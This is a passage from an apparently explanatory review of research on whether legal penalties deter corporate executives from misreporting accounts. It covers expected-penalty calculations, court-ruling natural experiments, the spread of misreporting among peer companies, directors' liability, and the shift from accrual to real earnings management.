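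Two acts of clemency are too few to show how often executives receive it, and most convicted executives cannot count on it. They would weaken deterrence if executives with political connections came to expect the same treatment. Political connections may also have reduced ordinary penalties. Fulmer and colleagues found that each additional $10,000 in annual political donations by an executive and the company's political committee was associated with a bar that was 53 days shorter and, for executives whom prosecutors charged, 89 fewer days in prison. The association held in several checks, but donors may differ from other executives in ways that the data do not capture.

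### Whether misreporting pays

Once misreporting comes to light, it usually costs executives more than they gained. In their 2018 draft, Amiram and colleagues estimated gains and losses for 499 executives in serious cases from 2003 onwards. The average gain was $10.1 million and the average loss $26.7 million. A few very rich executives raise both averages. The median gain was $0.9 million and the median loss $4.4 million.

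Most of the loss came from lower share values and lower future earnings. Arthur Knapp, the CFO of the computer-storage company OCZ Technology, lost about $7.1 million on his shares and $400,000 in future earnings. He also paid $130,000 in official repayments and fines, which made up less than 2 per cent of his total losses. The study put his gains at about $4.6 million, mostly on paper, from the rise in the shares he held, so he ended up roughly $3 million worse off.

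A large minority of executives profited from misreporting even after it was discovered. The share was 32.9 per cent in the published version, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2020), up from 25.9 per cent in the draft. It was 8.1 per cent for executives in SEC cases, 27.7 per cent for those in class actions and 43.5 per cent for those whose companies had issued restatements. According to the draft, nearly all the executives who profited had kept their jobs. If the executives had known their own gains and losses in advance and faced a 31 per cent chance of discovery, more than half could have expected to profit from misreporting.

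These figures probably overstate how often fraud pays. Nobody had accused the CEOs and CFOs in the restatement group of fraud. The study assumed they were responsible because they had certified the accounts. Judges had also dismissed nearly half of the class actions. Innocent executives are likely to keep their jobs, and the study then counts them as having got away with misconduct. When the draft left out the dismissed suits, the share of winners among executives in class actions fell from 24.1 to 14.0 per cent. The study also treated whole bonuses and all profits from stock sales as gains from misreporting, although executives might have earned some of that money with honest accounts.

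Karpoff and colleagues found that 93 per cent of executives pursued by the government lost their jobs, compared with 39 per cent of executives in the Columbia study by Amiram and colleagues. The gap is smaller than it first appears, because the government had pursued just 37 of the 499 executives in the Columbia study. Karpoff and colleagues also counted departures until the government's case ended, typically several years after the news broke, while Amiram and colleagues stopped counting after two years.

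The Columbia study also excluded anyone under criminal investigation, the people with the most to lose, because it could not assign a dollar value to prison time. Karpoff and colleagues measured penalties but did not compare them with what executives gained. The two studies therefore cannot show whether punishment became lighter after 2003. Both found that executives usually lose heavily once the government acts against them, and the Columbia study also found that many face only light penalties when it does not.

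### A worked calculation

The CFO from the first example would gain $2 million from false accounts. Suppose the CFO is 50, earns $1 million a year and owns $3 million of the company's stock.

An executive whose misreporting is discovered may first lose money on company stock. In a companion study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that the companies involved lost 38 per cent of their market value when the news came out. A fall of that size would take about $1.1 million off the CFO's stock, but part of it would only reverse a gain that the misreporting had produced, so $1 million is a fair round figure. The CFO's chance of losing the job is 39 per cent on the Columbia figures and 93 per cent on those of Karpoff and colleagues. A CFO who moves to a private company might earn about $200,000 a year, the median in a survey of 2014 pay. The drop in pay would cost the CFO about $6 million over eight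 years.

The expected penalty from official sanctions depends on the chances in the earlier table and on how severe the sanctions are. The low estimate assumes that a sanctioned CFO pays $100,000, receives no bar and has a 10 per cent chance of prison, with each year in prison equivalent to losing $1 million. The high estimate assumes that the CFO repays the $2 million, pays a penalty of the same size and receives a lifetime bar that costs another $5 million in pay. It also assumes a 28 per cent chance of prison, with each year there equivalent to losing $5 million on top of lost earnings. Both estimates use the average sentence of 4.3 years.

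Finally, suppose the CFO's legal defence and share of a class action settlement come to $6 million. The company and its insurers pay all of it, so it adds nothing to the CFO's expected penalty.

| Chance of discovery | Chance of losing the job | Official sanctions | Expected penalty | Does the $2 million gain exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | $0.8 million | Yes |
| Low | Low | High | $1.4 million | Yes |
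| High | Low | Low | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Low | High | Low | $1.6 million | Yes |
| Low | High | High | $2.1 million | No |
| High | Low | High | $2.6 million | No |
| High | High | Low | $3.0 million | No |
| High | High | High | $4.0 million | No |

The CFO refrains only if at least two of the three inputs are high. Official sanctions add at most $1.1 million to the expected loss, too little to deter the CFO without the losses from discovery itself. Even with the harshest outcome, the CFO's chance of being sanctioned would have to be about 13 per cent, nearly double the high estimate, for sanctions alone to outweigh the gain.

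Insurance affects the expected penalty more than the SEC and prosecutors do. If the CFO had to pay the $6 million personally whenever the misreporting was discovered, the expected penalty would rise by $1.4 million even at the low discovery rate, and would exceed $2 million in every row. This overstates the effect somewhat, because shareholders do not sue after every discovery.

Several other changes would flip the answer:

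- **The gain.** A CFO who stood to gain $1 million would refrain if just one of the three inputs were high. With a gain of $5 million, the CFO would misreport even if all three were high, although the sum to repay would be larger.
- **A job already at risk.** If honest figures would get the CFO dismissed anyway, the expected penalty falls to about $1.5 million even with everything else high.
- **A pardon.** If the CFO could rely on one, the total in the fifth row would fall from $2.1 million to $1.9 million, just below the gain.

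Delay weakens the threat further, because official sanctions arrive almost five years after the fraud ends. At an interest rate of 5.4 per cent, that wait cuts their present value by more than a fifth. But the calculation leaves out disgrace and the strain of a long investigation, and some people would not risk prison for any sum. It also assumes that the CFO judges the odds correctly, yet 60 per cent of CFOs in a survey cited by Amiram and colleagues said companies misreport because they expect nobody to notice.

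### When the executive did not plan to lie

The calculation assumes that the CFO knowingly chooses between true and false accounts, but many cases do not begin that way. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, read the SEC's enforcement releases on 49 companies from 1996 to 2003. They judged that only 13 cases involved, from the beginning, the intent required for a fraud claim. In those 13, the SEC described personal gain as the main motive. The companies invented revenue or hid debt more often than the other 36, and their executives were more likely to go to prison, and for longer.

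In the other 36 cases, an executive first made an accounting judgement that turned out to be too optimistic, or overstated profit slightly in the belief that later results would cover it. When those results didn't come, the executive began to misreport deliberately.

Overstatements grow quickly because each one usually borrows profit from a later period. Suppose a company earns $100 million every quarter but wants to report growth of $5 million a quarter. It reports $105 million by counting $5 million too early. The next quarter starts $5 million short, so reporting $110 million requires $15 million of borrowed profit. Reporting $115 million in the third quarter requires $30 million. The CFO may have made the first adjustment in good faith but is very unlikely to have made the third that way.

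Schrand and Zechman checked whether these companies had simply been unlucky. Similar companies had similar changes in underlying earnings without ending up in the same trouble, which suggests the 36 had been more optimistic at the start. Many were still hiring as their results declined. The evidence that their executives were unusually overconfident is weaker. The executives' pay fitted the theory because less of it depended on performance, but education and gender generally showed no significant difference. The classification also relies on the SEC's account of each executive's motives, which may reflect what the agency could prove.

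If this account is right, the threat of prison does little to deter the first step. An executive who believes the estimate does not think of it as an offence, and doubling the maximum sentence would not deter one who is sure that later sales will cover a small overstatement. The law also cannot easily punish the first step, because an executive who is honestly optimistic lacks scienter.

The threat becomes real when the executive realises that the figures are wrong, but by then it may encourage a cover-up. If all the high estimates in the worked example are right, admitting the problem would cost the CFO about $6.6 million in lost pay and stock, even if the authorities took no action. Hiding it would cost less, $4.0 million on average, because there is a good chance that nobody would find out. The CFO therefore has a financial reason to continue a fraud, even if they would have refused to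 start one on those terms.

Treating an early admission more leniently could reverse that choice. If a CFO who came forward had a 39 per cent chance of losing the job instead of 93 per cent, admitting the problem would cost the CFO about $3.3 million, which is less than hiding it would cost. The board has most control over that chance, because it decides whether to keep a CFO who reports a mistake.

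## Whether reporting improves when the legal threat rises

Most studies find that accounts change when judges or lawmakers alter the legal threat, usually by a modest amount. Even a modest change is more than one would expect, given that official sanctions added little to the CFO's expected loss in the worked example and that insurers pay for most shareholder suits. But the strongest evidence mostly concerns lawsuits against companies rather than penalties that executives pay themselves.

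### Why misreporting is hard to measure

Researchers can count only the misreporting that comes to light:

cases observed = companies that misreport × share of them that someone discovers

The number of discovered cases can rise even when misreporting falls. Suppose 100 companies misreport and investigators discover 33 of them. Tougher enforcement then persuades 30 of the companies to report honestly and raises the discovery rate to 60 per cent. Investigators now discover 42 of the remaining 70, so the count rises by more than a quarter although misreporting has fallen by 30 per cent. Weaker enforcement can likewise lower the count while misreporting rises.

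A company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, so restatements miss misreporting that nobody has detected. Many researchers therefore look at accruals, the entries that make profit differ from cash flow, such as a sale for which the customer has not yet paid. A statistical model predicts the accruals that a company of a certain size and growth should have. Researchers call the rest discretionary and treat a high figure as a sign of accrual-based earnings management. They can calculate this figure for every company, whether or not it has been caught, but it can also be high because a company's business is unusual.

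A third measure is conditional conservatism, which means recording bad news sooner than good news. A conservative company writes down a failing factory at once but waits for a sale before it records a gain on its land. Investors often welcome this caution because managers usually want to do the opposite. But it is still a bias, so greater conservatism does not necessarily make accounts more accurate.

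Even a perfect measure of reporting quality would not show what caused a change. Companies with bad accounts attract more lawsuits, so a simple comparison would make lawsuits appear to worsen reporting. The effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's legal threat is also hard to isolate. Besides the certificates and longer prison terms, the Act brought new checks on internal controls, independent audit committees and a new regulator for auditors, all soon after the stock market crash and the collapse of Arthur Andersen. *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (Khan and Wald, 2015) cites two studies that found less accrual-based earnings management after the Act, but neither finding shows how much of the improvement came from the threat to executives.

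More convincing studies look for a legal change that affected some companies and not others. They then calculate a difference-in-differences:

effect = change at affected companies − change at unaffected companies

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

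### Share prices and the first certificates

The SEC's order of June 2002 required certificates only from companies with revenue above $1.2 billion, so researchers might have been able to compare those companies' reporting with that of smaller ones. But the SEC extended certification to all public companies on August 29, about two weeks after the main deadline. That left too little time for the two groups' accounts to diverge, so researchers studied share prices instead.

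They used an event study. The researcher estimates how a share normally moves with the market, predicts its return on the day of the certificate, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, should be positive if investors had doubted the accounts and the signature reassured them.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, examined the 688 companies that had to certify by August 14. They found that share prices did not react significantly when executives certified, or on August 15 at companies whose executives had missed the deadline. More than 95 per cent of the companies had met it, and the rest were already bankrupt or known to have accounting problems. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market had already sorted out which companies were good or bad.

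Banks seemed to be different. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found positive abnormal returns at 40 large banking groups, all of which certified on time. The 2005 draft puts the total gain at 0.85 to 1 per cent of a bank's market value. Only banks that certified at least five days early had a significant gain on the day they certified. Hirtle suggests that the first few certificates resolved most of the doubt about the rest.

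She attributes the conflicting results to the difficulty outsiders have in assessing banks. A bank's main assets are loans to borrowers about whom investors know little, and it can change its other holdings quickly. Investors could therefore learn more from a signature at a bank than from one at a retailer, and an average over 688 companies would hide the effect. The gains were larger at banks with more hard-to-judge assets, which supports her explanation.

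The bank results warrant caution. The Federal Reserve already checked these banks' figures, so investors arguably had less need of reassurance from a CEO. All 40 banks also certified within about two weeks, so any other good news for large banks in that period could look like an effect of the certificates. The disagreement extends beyond banks. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for certifying companies generally. Griffin and Lont, in *Taking the Oath*, found no abnormal returns but, according to Hirtle, did find that share prices became more volatile around the certification dates.

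None of these studies tests whether executives prepared their accounts more honestly. If prices did not move, the certificate may have been worthless, or investors may have correctly expected almost everyone to sign. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014), which studied accounts rather than prices, found that companies whose executives had certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. That is weak evidence that compulsory certification improves reporting, since executives with honest accounts have the least to lose by volunteering.

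### The Silicon Graphics ruling

The best-known natural experiment concerns shareholder lawsuits. On July 2, 1999, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled in a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics that investors must allege facts pointing to deliberate recklessness. The ruling changed the circuit from one of the easiest in which to sue to the hardest. If lawsuits deter misreporting, companies' accounts there should have worsened relative to those elsewhere.

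Hopkins (2018), in *Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?*, found that class actions did deter misreporting. In the 2012 version, Hopkins explains why the court ruling used in the study makes a good test. The ruling surprised lawyers and newspapers reported it widely, so executives probably knew about it. More than 85 per cent of class actions end up in the court district where the company has its headquarters, so executives could tell whether the ruling protected them. The court also assigns judges to cases at random. The three judges in this case split two to one, and the majority were among the most conservative in the circuit, so the decision probably had little to do with the state of local companies' accounts.

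#### What Hopkins measured

For the 2012 version, Hopkins compared public companies' quarterly reports from the two years before the ruling with those from the two years after. About a quarter of the reports came from companies in the Ninth Circuit. The high-risk group was companies with more than $100 million in assets in the industries that investors sued most often: biotechnology, computer hardware and software, electronics, and retailing.

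The first measure, discretionary revenue, looks for sales that a company records too early. Such sales leave a trail, because revenue rises but the customer has not paid. In simplified form,

change in unpaid bills = normal share of the change in revenue + discretionary revenue

The second measure is restatements. Hopkins counted only serious ones, where the company mentioned fraud, the SEC disclosed an investigation or shareholders sued. The table gives the averages before Hopkins adjusted for other differences between companies.

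| Measure | Companies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary revenue, as a share of assets | High-risk, Ninth Circuit | −0.3% | 0.5% | +0.8 points |
| | High-risk, elsewhere | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.3 points |
| Quarterly reports later restated | All, Ninth Circuit | 2.3% | 4.9% | +2.6 points |
| | All, elsewhere | 1.3% | 2.6% | +1.3 points |

For high-risk companies, the difference-in-differences estimate for discretionary revenue is 1.1 per cent of assets. At the average high-risk company in the Ninth Circuit, discretionary revenue rose by $13.5 million a quarter, or 3.7 per cent of the company's revenue. It did not change at other companies in the circuit.

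After adjustments, restatements rose by 1.9 percentage points more in the Ninth Circuit than elsewhere. For the high-risk group, the main regression gives 4.2 points, although Hopkins describes the increase in the text as nearly 3 points. The remaining companies again showed no detectable effect.

The ruling seems to have ended unusual caution in recording revenue. Before 1999 the high-risk western companies had been slower than others to record sales, and afterwards they were about average. To find out whether the change misled anyone, Hopkins looked at how share prices responded when revenue beat expectations. The response fell by nearly 30 per cent at these companies, as if investors had begun to trust the figures less. That result mostly disappeared when Hopkins used shorter periods, but the results for revenue and restatements did not.

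#### How far to trust the result

Restatement rates roughly doubled in both groups, but the Ninth Circuit started from a higher rate, which weakens the comparison. If some national change had doubled restatements everywhere, the Ninth Circuit's rate would have risen from 2.3 to 4.6 per cent even without the ruling, close to the actual figure of 4.9 per cent. Hopkins's regressions adjust for company size, sales growth and other factors, but they also measure the effect in percentage points, so they have the same weakness.

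The collapse of the internet bubble in 2000 may also have affected the results, because Silicon Valley is in the Ninth Circuit. Hopkins compared high-risk companies with others in the same industries, but a Californian internet company may have had a harder time that year than an electronics manufacturer in Ohio. The restatement database began only in January 2000, so it left out early misreporting that companies had already corrected. This would distort the comparison if western companies corrected their accounts faster than others, although Hopkins found no difference in average speed.

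Hopkins also used one-sided tests, which check only for a rise in misreporting and so make a rise easier to confirm. The 4.2-point increase would not be significant at the 5 per cent level in the more usual two-sided test.

Other evidence supports the result. The change in discretionary revenue was largest when Hopkins used the true date of the ruling and shrank when he substituted earlier or later dates. It also appeared when he compared only the quarters just before and after the ruling, which leaves little time for anything else to have caused it. The count of serious restatements rose even though lawsuits helped to define them, so fewer lawsuits should have lowered it.

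The 2018 version adds a test using share prices. *In re Silicon Graphics Inc*, by Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard, found that western technology companies gained value on average when the ruling came out. Investors evidently expected to save more from avoiding weak suits than they would lose from worse behaviour. Hopkins found that the rise in restatements was concentrated among the companies whose share prices had reacted worst, which were also the ones most likely to face well-founded suits.

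#### A study that found no surge

Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Does Shareholder Litigation Risk Cause Public Firms to Delist?*, used the same ruling and reached a different conclusion about accounts. They found that class actions in the Ninth Circuit fell by about 30 per cent. But when they compared western companies with similar ones elsewhere from 1996 to 2002, they found no detectable change in discretionary accruals, unusual spending cuts or SEC accounting cases. They suggest that the ruling reduced the threat of a suit without removing it.

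Part of the disagreement may come from what each study could detect. The SEC brings so few accounting cases that even a real increase in misreporting might not show up in them. Hopkins also found the clearest effects in revenue at high-risk companies, and an average over all accruals at all companies could hide those effects. But the two studies conflict on one point, because Hopkins reported in 2012 that discretionary accruals had risen in both the high-risk group and the rest. Hopkins used a different statistical model of normal accruals from Brogaard and colleagues, so the result may depend on the choice of model, which would make it a weak basis for policy.

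Restatements could also have risen in the west because the ruling kept some companies with poor accounts on the stock market, even if no executive had become less honest. Brogaard and colleagues raise this possibility but do not pursue it. Their main finding is that the ruling made western companies about 2 percentage points less likely to leave the stock market in a given year.

### Other rulings and other courts

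*Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) examined two rulings that moved the legal threat in opposite directions, which makes it harder to attribute the results to other events that coincided with one of them. The earlier ruling raised the bar for shareholder suits in the Ninth Circuit. The Supreme Court's 2007 decision in Tellabs made the test for these suits more uniform, which lowered the bar there. The study used 27,925 annual observations of companies from 1995 to 2002 for the first change and 19,930 from 2003 to 2011 for the second.

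Western companies' accounts became less conservative relative to other companies' after 1999 and more conservative after 2007. Both shifts were larger at companies that had faced a higher risk of being sued. The internet crash could explain the first shift and the financial crisis the second, but the results held when Chen and colleagues left out technology companies and companies with disclosed financial assets. This is good evidence that lawsuits affect accounting, but whether they make it more accurate is less clear, since a company afraid of being sued for overstating its profit may understate it instead.

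Franke, Huang and Li (2021), in *Securities Law Precedents, Litigation Risk, and Misreporting*, object to relying on famous rulings at all. Appeals courts in three other circuits also decided accounting cases in 1999, so companies outside the Ninth Circuit were not an unchanged comparison group. They instead collected 438 appeals court decisions from all the circuits between 1996 and 2018. They scored a circuit as more lenient each time its court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit, and as less lenient each time it reversed a dismissal.

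Three additional lenient decisions on accounting reduced the chance that investors would sue a misreporting company by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 15.6 per cent. They also raised the share of companies that misreported, judging by later restatements, from 9.8 per cent to about 12 per cent. The results held when Franke and colleagues excluded the years around Silicon Graphics, Tellabs and other prominent rulings.

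On these figures, a company that misreports becomes only slightly less likely to be sued, yet the number of companies that misreport grows by more than a fifth, which looks like too large a response. Managers may watch the courts more closely than the small sums they personally pay would suggest. Or courts may become lenient when and where financial reporting is getting worse for other reasons.

Leniency affected only cases in which investors would have struggled to prove what the managers intended. It made no difference to clear fraud, which makes sense because an executive who invents customers will probably be sued successfully under any standard. Many frauds begin with optimistic judgements, which the threat of prison hardly affects. The result suggests that civil suits can influence these judgements. A finance department that expects hostile lawyers to read its files has reason to question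 a doubtful figure, even if no one considers it a crime.

These court rulings changed the threat to companies and to the executives whom investors sue alongside them. Since the company and its insurers pay the costs of both, the studies cannot show that executives feared for their own money. Executives may have wanted to avoid publicity and questioning under oath, or their boards and lawyers may have insisted on caution. The evidence on whether lawsuits harm careers is mixed. Hopkins cites one study in which directors gained seats on other boards after investors sued their company, and another in which they lost such seats.

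### How companies react when another is caught

Enforcement can also deter executives whom nobody has accused. In *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal studied cases from 1976 to 2006. They found that after a company faced an SEC case or a class action, others in its industry reduced their discretionary accruals by 14 to 22 per cent of their average return on assets, which is profit divided by assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets and a typical profit of $50 million, that means reporting $7 million to $11 million less profit.

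Isolated cases had no effect on peer companies, which responded only when enforcement in their industry was repeated and sustained. This fits the finding in criminology that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Peers may see a single prosecution as another company's bad luck. At its recent pace, the SEC alone cannot sustain enforcement in more than a handful of industries.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. Accruals tend to reverse by themselves, because a sale that a company records early cannot be recorded again when the cash arrives. If enforcers step in when an industry's accruals are unusually high, some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

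Restatements that go unpunished may encourage other companies to misreport. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, studied 2,376 restatements from 1997 to 2008 by companies that had inflated their profit. After a restatement was announced, other companies in the same industry or metropolitan area became more likely to start misreporting. They often manipulated the same account, as if they had copied the restating company. Misreporting did not spread in this way when the SEC or shareholders took action against the restating company.

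Companies in the same industry may misreport because they face the same pressures. Kedia and colleagues addressed this by using the delay between misreporting and its exposure, which averaged 2.6 years. They separately counted peers that started misreporting during that delay, since those peers could not have been responding to the announcement, and looked for an additional rise in misreporting after the news became public.

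A second explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that executives may have avoided imitating some companies because the conduct was too extreme for them, not because they saw it punished. Peers also did not copy the most severe misreporting, and the SEC and plaintiffs' lawyers tend to pursue severe cases.

The spread of misreporting stopped from 2003 to 2005 and returned from 2006 to 2008. Kedia and colleagues suggest that the enforcement that came with Sarbanes-Oxley frightened executives only temporarily. The certification requirements and maximum sentences were the same in both periods, so if this is right, the written penalties alone did not sustain the deterrent effect.

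Executives' awareness of enforcement may matter as much as the amount of enforcement. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that companies closer to an SEC office, or in areas with more past enforcement, were less likely to restate their accounts. The SEC was also more likely to investigate companies near its offices. More investigation should uncover more errors, so the lower number of restatements probably isn't due only to errors going undetected. Companies near SEC offices may still differ from remote ones in other ways, such as the quality of the accountants they can hire.

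None of these spillover studies separates peers that saw an executive punished from those that saw only a company penalized, so their results mix the effects of threats to companies with those of threats to people.

### When the threat is personal

Changes in directors' liability come closer to testing the effect of personal threats. After the Trans Union decision, every state acted to limit what directors could owe for carelessness. Most let companies waive this liability in their charters, as Delaware did. Six lowered the standard of care for directors at every company incorporated in them, and Virginia capped damages at the larger of $100,000 and the director's annual pay.

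States passed laws reducing directors' liability in different years between 1986 and 2002. The laws generally protected outside directors, who supervise the executives, but did not reduce the executives' own liability. Basu and Liang (2018), in *Director-Liability-Reduction Laws and Conditional Conservatism*, used the differences in timing to compare companies in states that had passed a law with companies in states that had not yet done so.

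Accounts became less conservative after a state passed its law reducing directors' legal liability. The change was concentrated in current assets, such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, where managers have to estimate how much they will eventually collect. It was smaller at companies with powerful shareholders or lenders, who could demand caution themselves. Companies also became more likely to leave the largest audit firms. Basu and Liang conclude that directors supervised the accounts less closely when they faced less legal risk.

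Khan and Wald found that companies whose directors had protection against personal liability used more discretionary accruals. The pattern also appeared among Delaware companies alone, where the only legal difference was in their charters, and within the same company when it gained or lost protection. Auditors charged the protected companies more, perhaps because they expected more work or risk.

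Khan and Wald found the link only after Sarbanes-Oxley, whereas Basu and Liang found effects from earlier laws. They measured different things, and the Act may have made directors' liability matter more. Khan and Wald report that earnings management fell after 2002 whether or not directors had protection, but fell further where they lacked it. This is some of the best evidence that personal liability strengthened the Act's effect, although a company's choice of protection may reflect other aspects of its board's behavior.

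Almost all of these directors had insurance, so they were unlikely to lose much of their own money even without the waiver. Khan and Wald think the directors wanted to avoid the time, expense and bad publicity of a suit. They also found that a company's promise to indemnify its directors made little difference to its accounts. If they are right about the directors' motives, making it harder to sue directors may weaken deterrence more than arranging for someone else to pay.

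Research on insurance suggests the opposite. Khan and Wald cite a 2008 study by Chung and Wynn, who found that Canadian companies with more directors' and officers' insurance reported less conservatively. Insurance may make managers careless, but managers who know that their accounts are risky also have the most reason to buy extra cover. These two explanations cannot be distinguished by comparing companies.

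There has been no equally clean test of executives' own liability. The 2002 certificates came with too many other reforms for researchers to isolate their effect, and the state laws changed the legal position of the people who supervise executives. Delaware's 2022 waiver applies to CEOs and CFOs, but companies choose whether to adopt it, and with its exceptions, it may reduce the legal threat too little to have a visible effect on accounts.

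## What executives do instead and who declines to serve

Executives can manage profit by changing how they run the business instead of how they account for it, so a fall in accrual-based earnings management does not prove that they have stopped. Cutting research spending to reach a profit target is usually legal, and the accounts that report the lower spending are accurate. A harsher penalty for false accounts may therefore push managers towards conduct that costs shareholders more. It may also deter capable people from taking jobs that carry the liability.

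### One quarter, two ways to reach the target

Suppose a company is heading for a quarterly profit of $96 million when analysts expect $100 million. Customers owe it $200 million, and its finance staff expect 5 per cent of that to go unpaid. If the CFO lowers the estimate to 3 per cent, profit before tax rises by $4 million. The CFO could instead postpone a $4 million research project until the next quarter. Accounting rules generally count research spending as a cost straight away, so the delay also adds $4 million.

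The new estimate is false if the CFO does not believe it, and an auditor can check it against customers' past payments. An auditor has nothing to correct when the company postpones the project, because the company really did not spend the money. But the delay may do more damage, because a late product launch might permanently cost the company $6 million, while the estimate only moves profit from one quarter to another.

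Suppose a CFO will receive a $200,000 bonus for reaching a target, and can reach it either by falsifying an estimate or by postponing research. The false estimate carries an expected penalty of $50,000. Postponing the research would cost shareholders $6 million, of which the CFO, who owns 1 per cent of the stock, would bear $60,000. Either method is worth it to the CFO, but the false estimate is cheaper. If a new law raises the expected penalty to $250,000, falsifying the estimate no longer pays, but postponing the research still does. The accounts would then be accurate, but shareholders would lose $6 million.

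With a second method available, a calculating executive refrains only if

the smaller of p × f and k > G

where k is what it costs the executive personally to change the business. Raising the penalty for false accounts does nothing to k unless the executive also has to lie about the change.

### The shift after Sarbanes-Oxley

In a 2005 survey, 80 per cent of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced value. Cohen, Dey and Lys cite that survey in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (2007). They tested whether companies had switched methods after the Act, using 87,217 annual observations of 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005.

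For accruals, they measured the size of the discretionary part, regardless of whether it raised or lowered profit. For real earnings management, they looked for the price discounts, overproduction and cuts in discretionary spending that *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) had found at companies avoiding a loss. They compared each company's costs with what was normal for its industry, year and sales. The table shows how far each measure was from its long-term trend, in percentage points of the company's assets.

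| Measure | 2000–2001 | 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Unusual production costs | +0.8 (not significant) | +3.2 |
| Unusual spending on research, advertising and overheads | +0.8 | −1.1 |

Discretionary accruals averaged 11 per cent of assets over the whole period, so the fall was noticeable but left most of them in place. After the Act, they also fell from 7.3 to 5.2 per cent of assets at companies that barely avoided a loss, where managers had the clearest motive to use them.

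The evidence for the rise in real earnings management is less clear. Cohen and colleagues added their measures into one index, but managers inflate profit both by raising production and by cutting spending, and these two methods move the index in opposite directions. The index was also almost as far above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before the Act, as it was afterward. The separate measures in the table fit the timing of the Act better.

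The study has no unaffected comparison group, so something other than the legal threat may have caused both trends. Wilson (2006), in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, lists greater auditor independence and public awareness, alongside executives' liability, as reasons why managing accruals became less attractive. The economy had also weakened, and a company with disappointing sales may cut its research budget and accumulate unsold stock without intending to mislead. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for economic growth and for executives' stock options, which had risen with accruals before the Act, but they still decline to credit the Act alone.

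Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) repeated the analysis in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* Their results support many of the original conclusions, but the two trends depend partly on the choice of sample and statistical model. They also found that the trade-off between the two methods weakened after the Act, the opposite of what one would expect if the Act had made it more important.

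Better evidence comes from the letters SEC staff send to question a company's filings, because companies receive them at different times. *The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) compared companies that received a letter with similar companies that did not. After a letter, accrual-based earnings management fell and real earnings management rose, with no significant change in the total. The shift followed letters about estimates and accruals, but not letters only about reclassifying an item. It was weaker where large institutional investors owned much of the stock.

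This result concerns scrutiny more than punishment, because a comment letter is not a penalty. It still fits the example closely, since SEC staff ask about the bad-debt estimate and are unlikely to ask why a research project started late.

If companies did switch to real earnings management, shareholders probably lost money. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports that the rise in this practice reduced the value of companies and that investors were slow to notice.

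### Why lawsuits may deter both methods

The threat of lawsuits seems to discourage real earnings management rather than encourage it. Huang, Roychowdhury and Sletten (2020), in *Does litigation encourage or deter real earnings management?*, studied the Silicon Graphics ruling, which made shareholder suits harder to win in the western states. After the ruling, real earnings management at western companies rose by about 10 per cent of a standard deviation relative to companies elsewhere. It should have fallen if executives had been using it only to avoid suits over their accounts.

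The rise is modest, but it held up under several checks. The two groups had not been diverging before the ruling, and the result held when Huang and colleagues left out technology companies. They also found more real earnings management after 23 states made derivative suits harder to bring, at various dates from 1989 to 2005.

Huang and colleagues think that lawsuits deter real earnings management because executives usually have to mislead investors to hide it. For example, a company can raise this quarter's profit by overproducing. Factory rent stays the same however much the company makes, so higher output lowers the rent assigned to each unit. The company deducts rent only for the units it sells, and the rest stays in inventory. However, analysts can see the inventory growing and will ask executives about it.

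Shareholders alleged that Green Mountain Coffee overproduced in this way while its managers told investors they were struggling to meet demand. The company settled for $36.5 million in 2018. Hospira, a medical products company, paid $60 million to settle claims that it had presented cuts in quality control as a drive for efficiency. In both cases the business decision was probably lawful, but shareholders could sue over how the company had explained it.

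The CFO in the example faces the same difficulty. If an analyst asks why research spending fell, falsely saying that the project is on schedule raises k by creating a risk of being sued. Telling the truth is safe but defeats the purpose, because investors would see that the company had raised current profit at the expense of future profit. Consistent with this, real earnings management rose more at western companies that used unusually optimistic language, that narrowly met their targets, or whose executives were selling stock outside their normal pattern.

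The conflicting findings can both be right if the threats cover different conduct. A letter about accruals makes manipulating accruals riskier without changing the risk of real earnings management, while shareholders can sue over any misleading statement, including one about production or research. Even among the western companies, real earnings management rose most where discretionary accruals were low. The overall threat may therefore influence how much executives manage profit, while the relative risk of each method influences which one they choose.

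Sarbanes-Oxley is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it raised the penalties for fraud of every kind. The explanation works only if executives experienced the Act mainly as closer checking of their accounts. That is plausible, given how much of the Act concerned auditors and internal controls, but no study has established it. Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of weakening a threat, and strengthening one may not have the exact opposite effect.

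### Directors who left in India and Sweden

Liability can also change who is willing to take the job. Until 2014, Indian company law held managing directors and others who ran a company day to day responsible for its offences, but not independent directors, who only supervise. A new Companies Act then made independent directors liable for wrongdoing that they knew of and agreed to, or that happened because they had not acted diligently.

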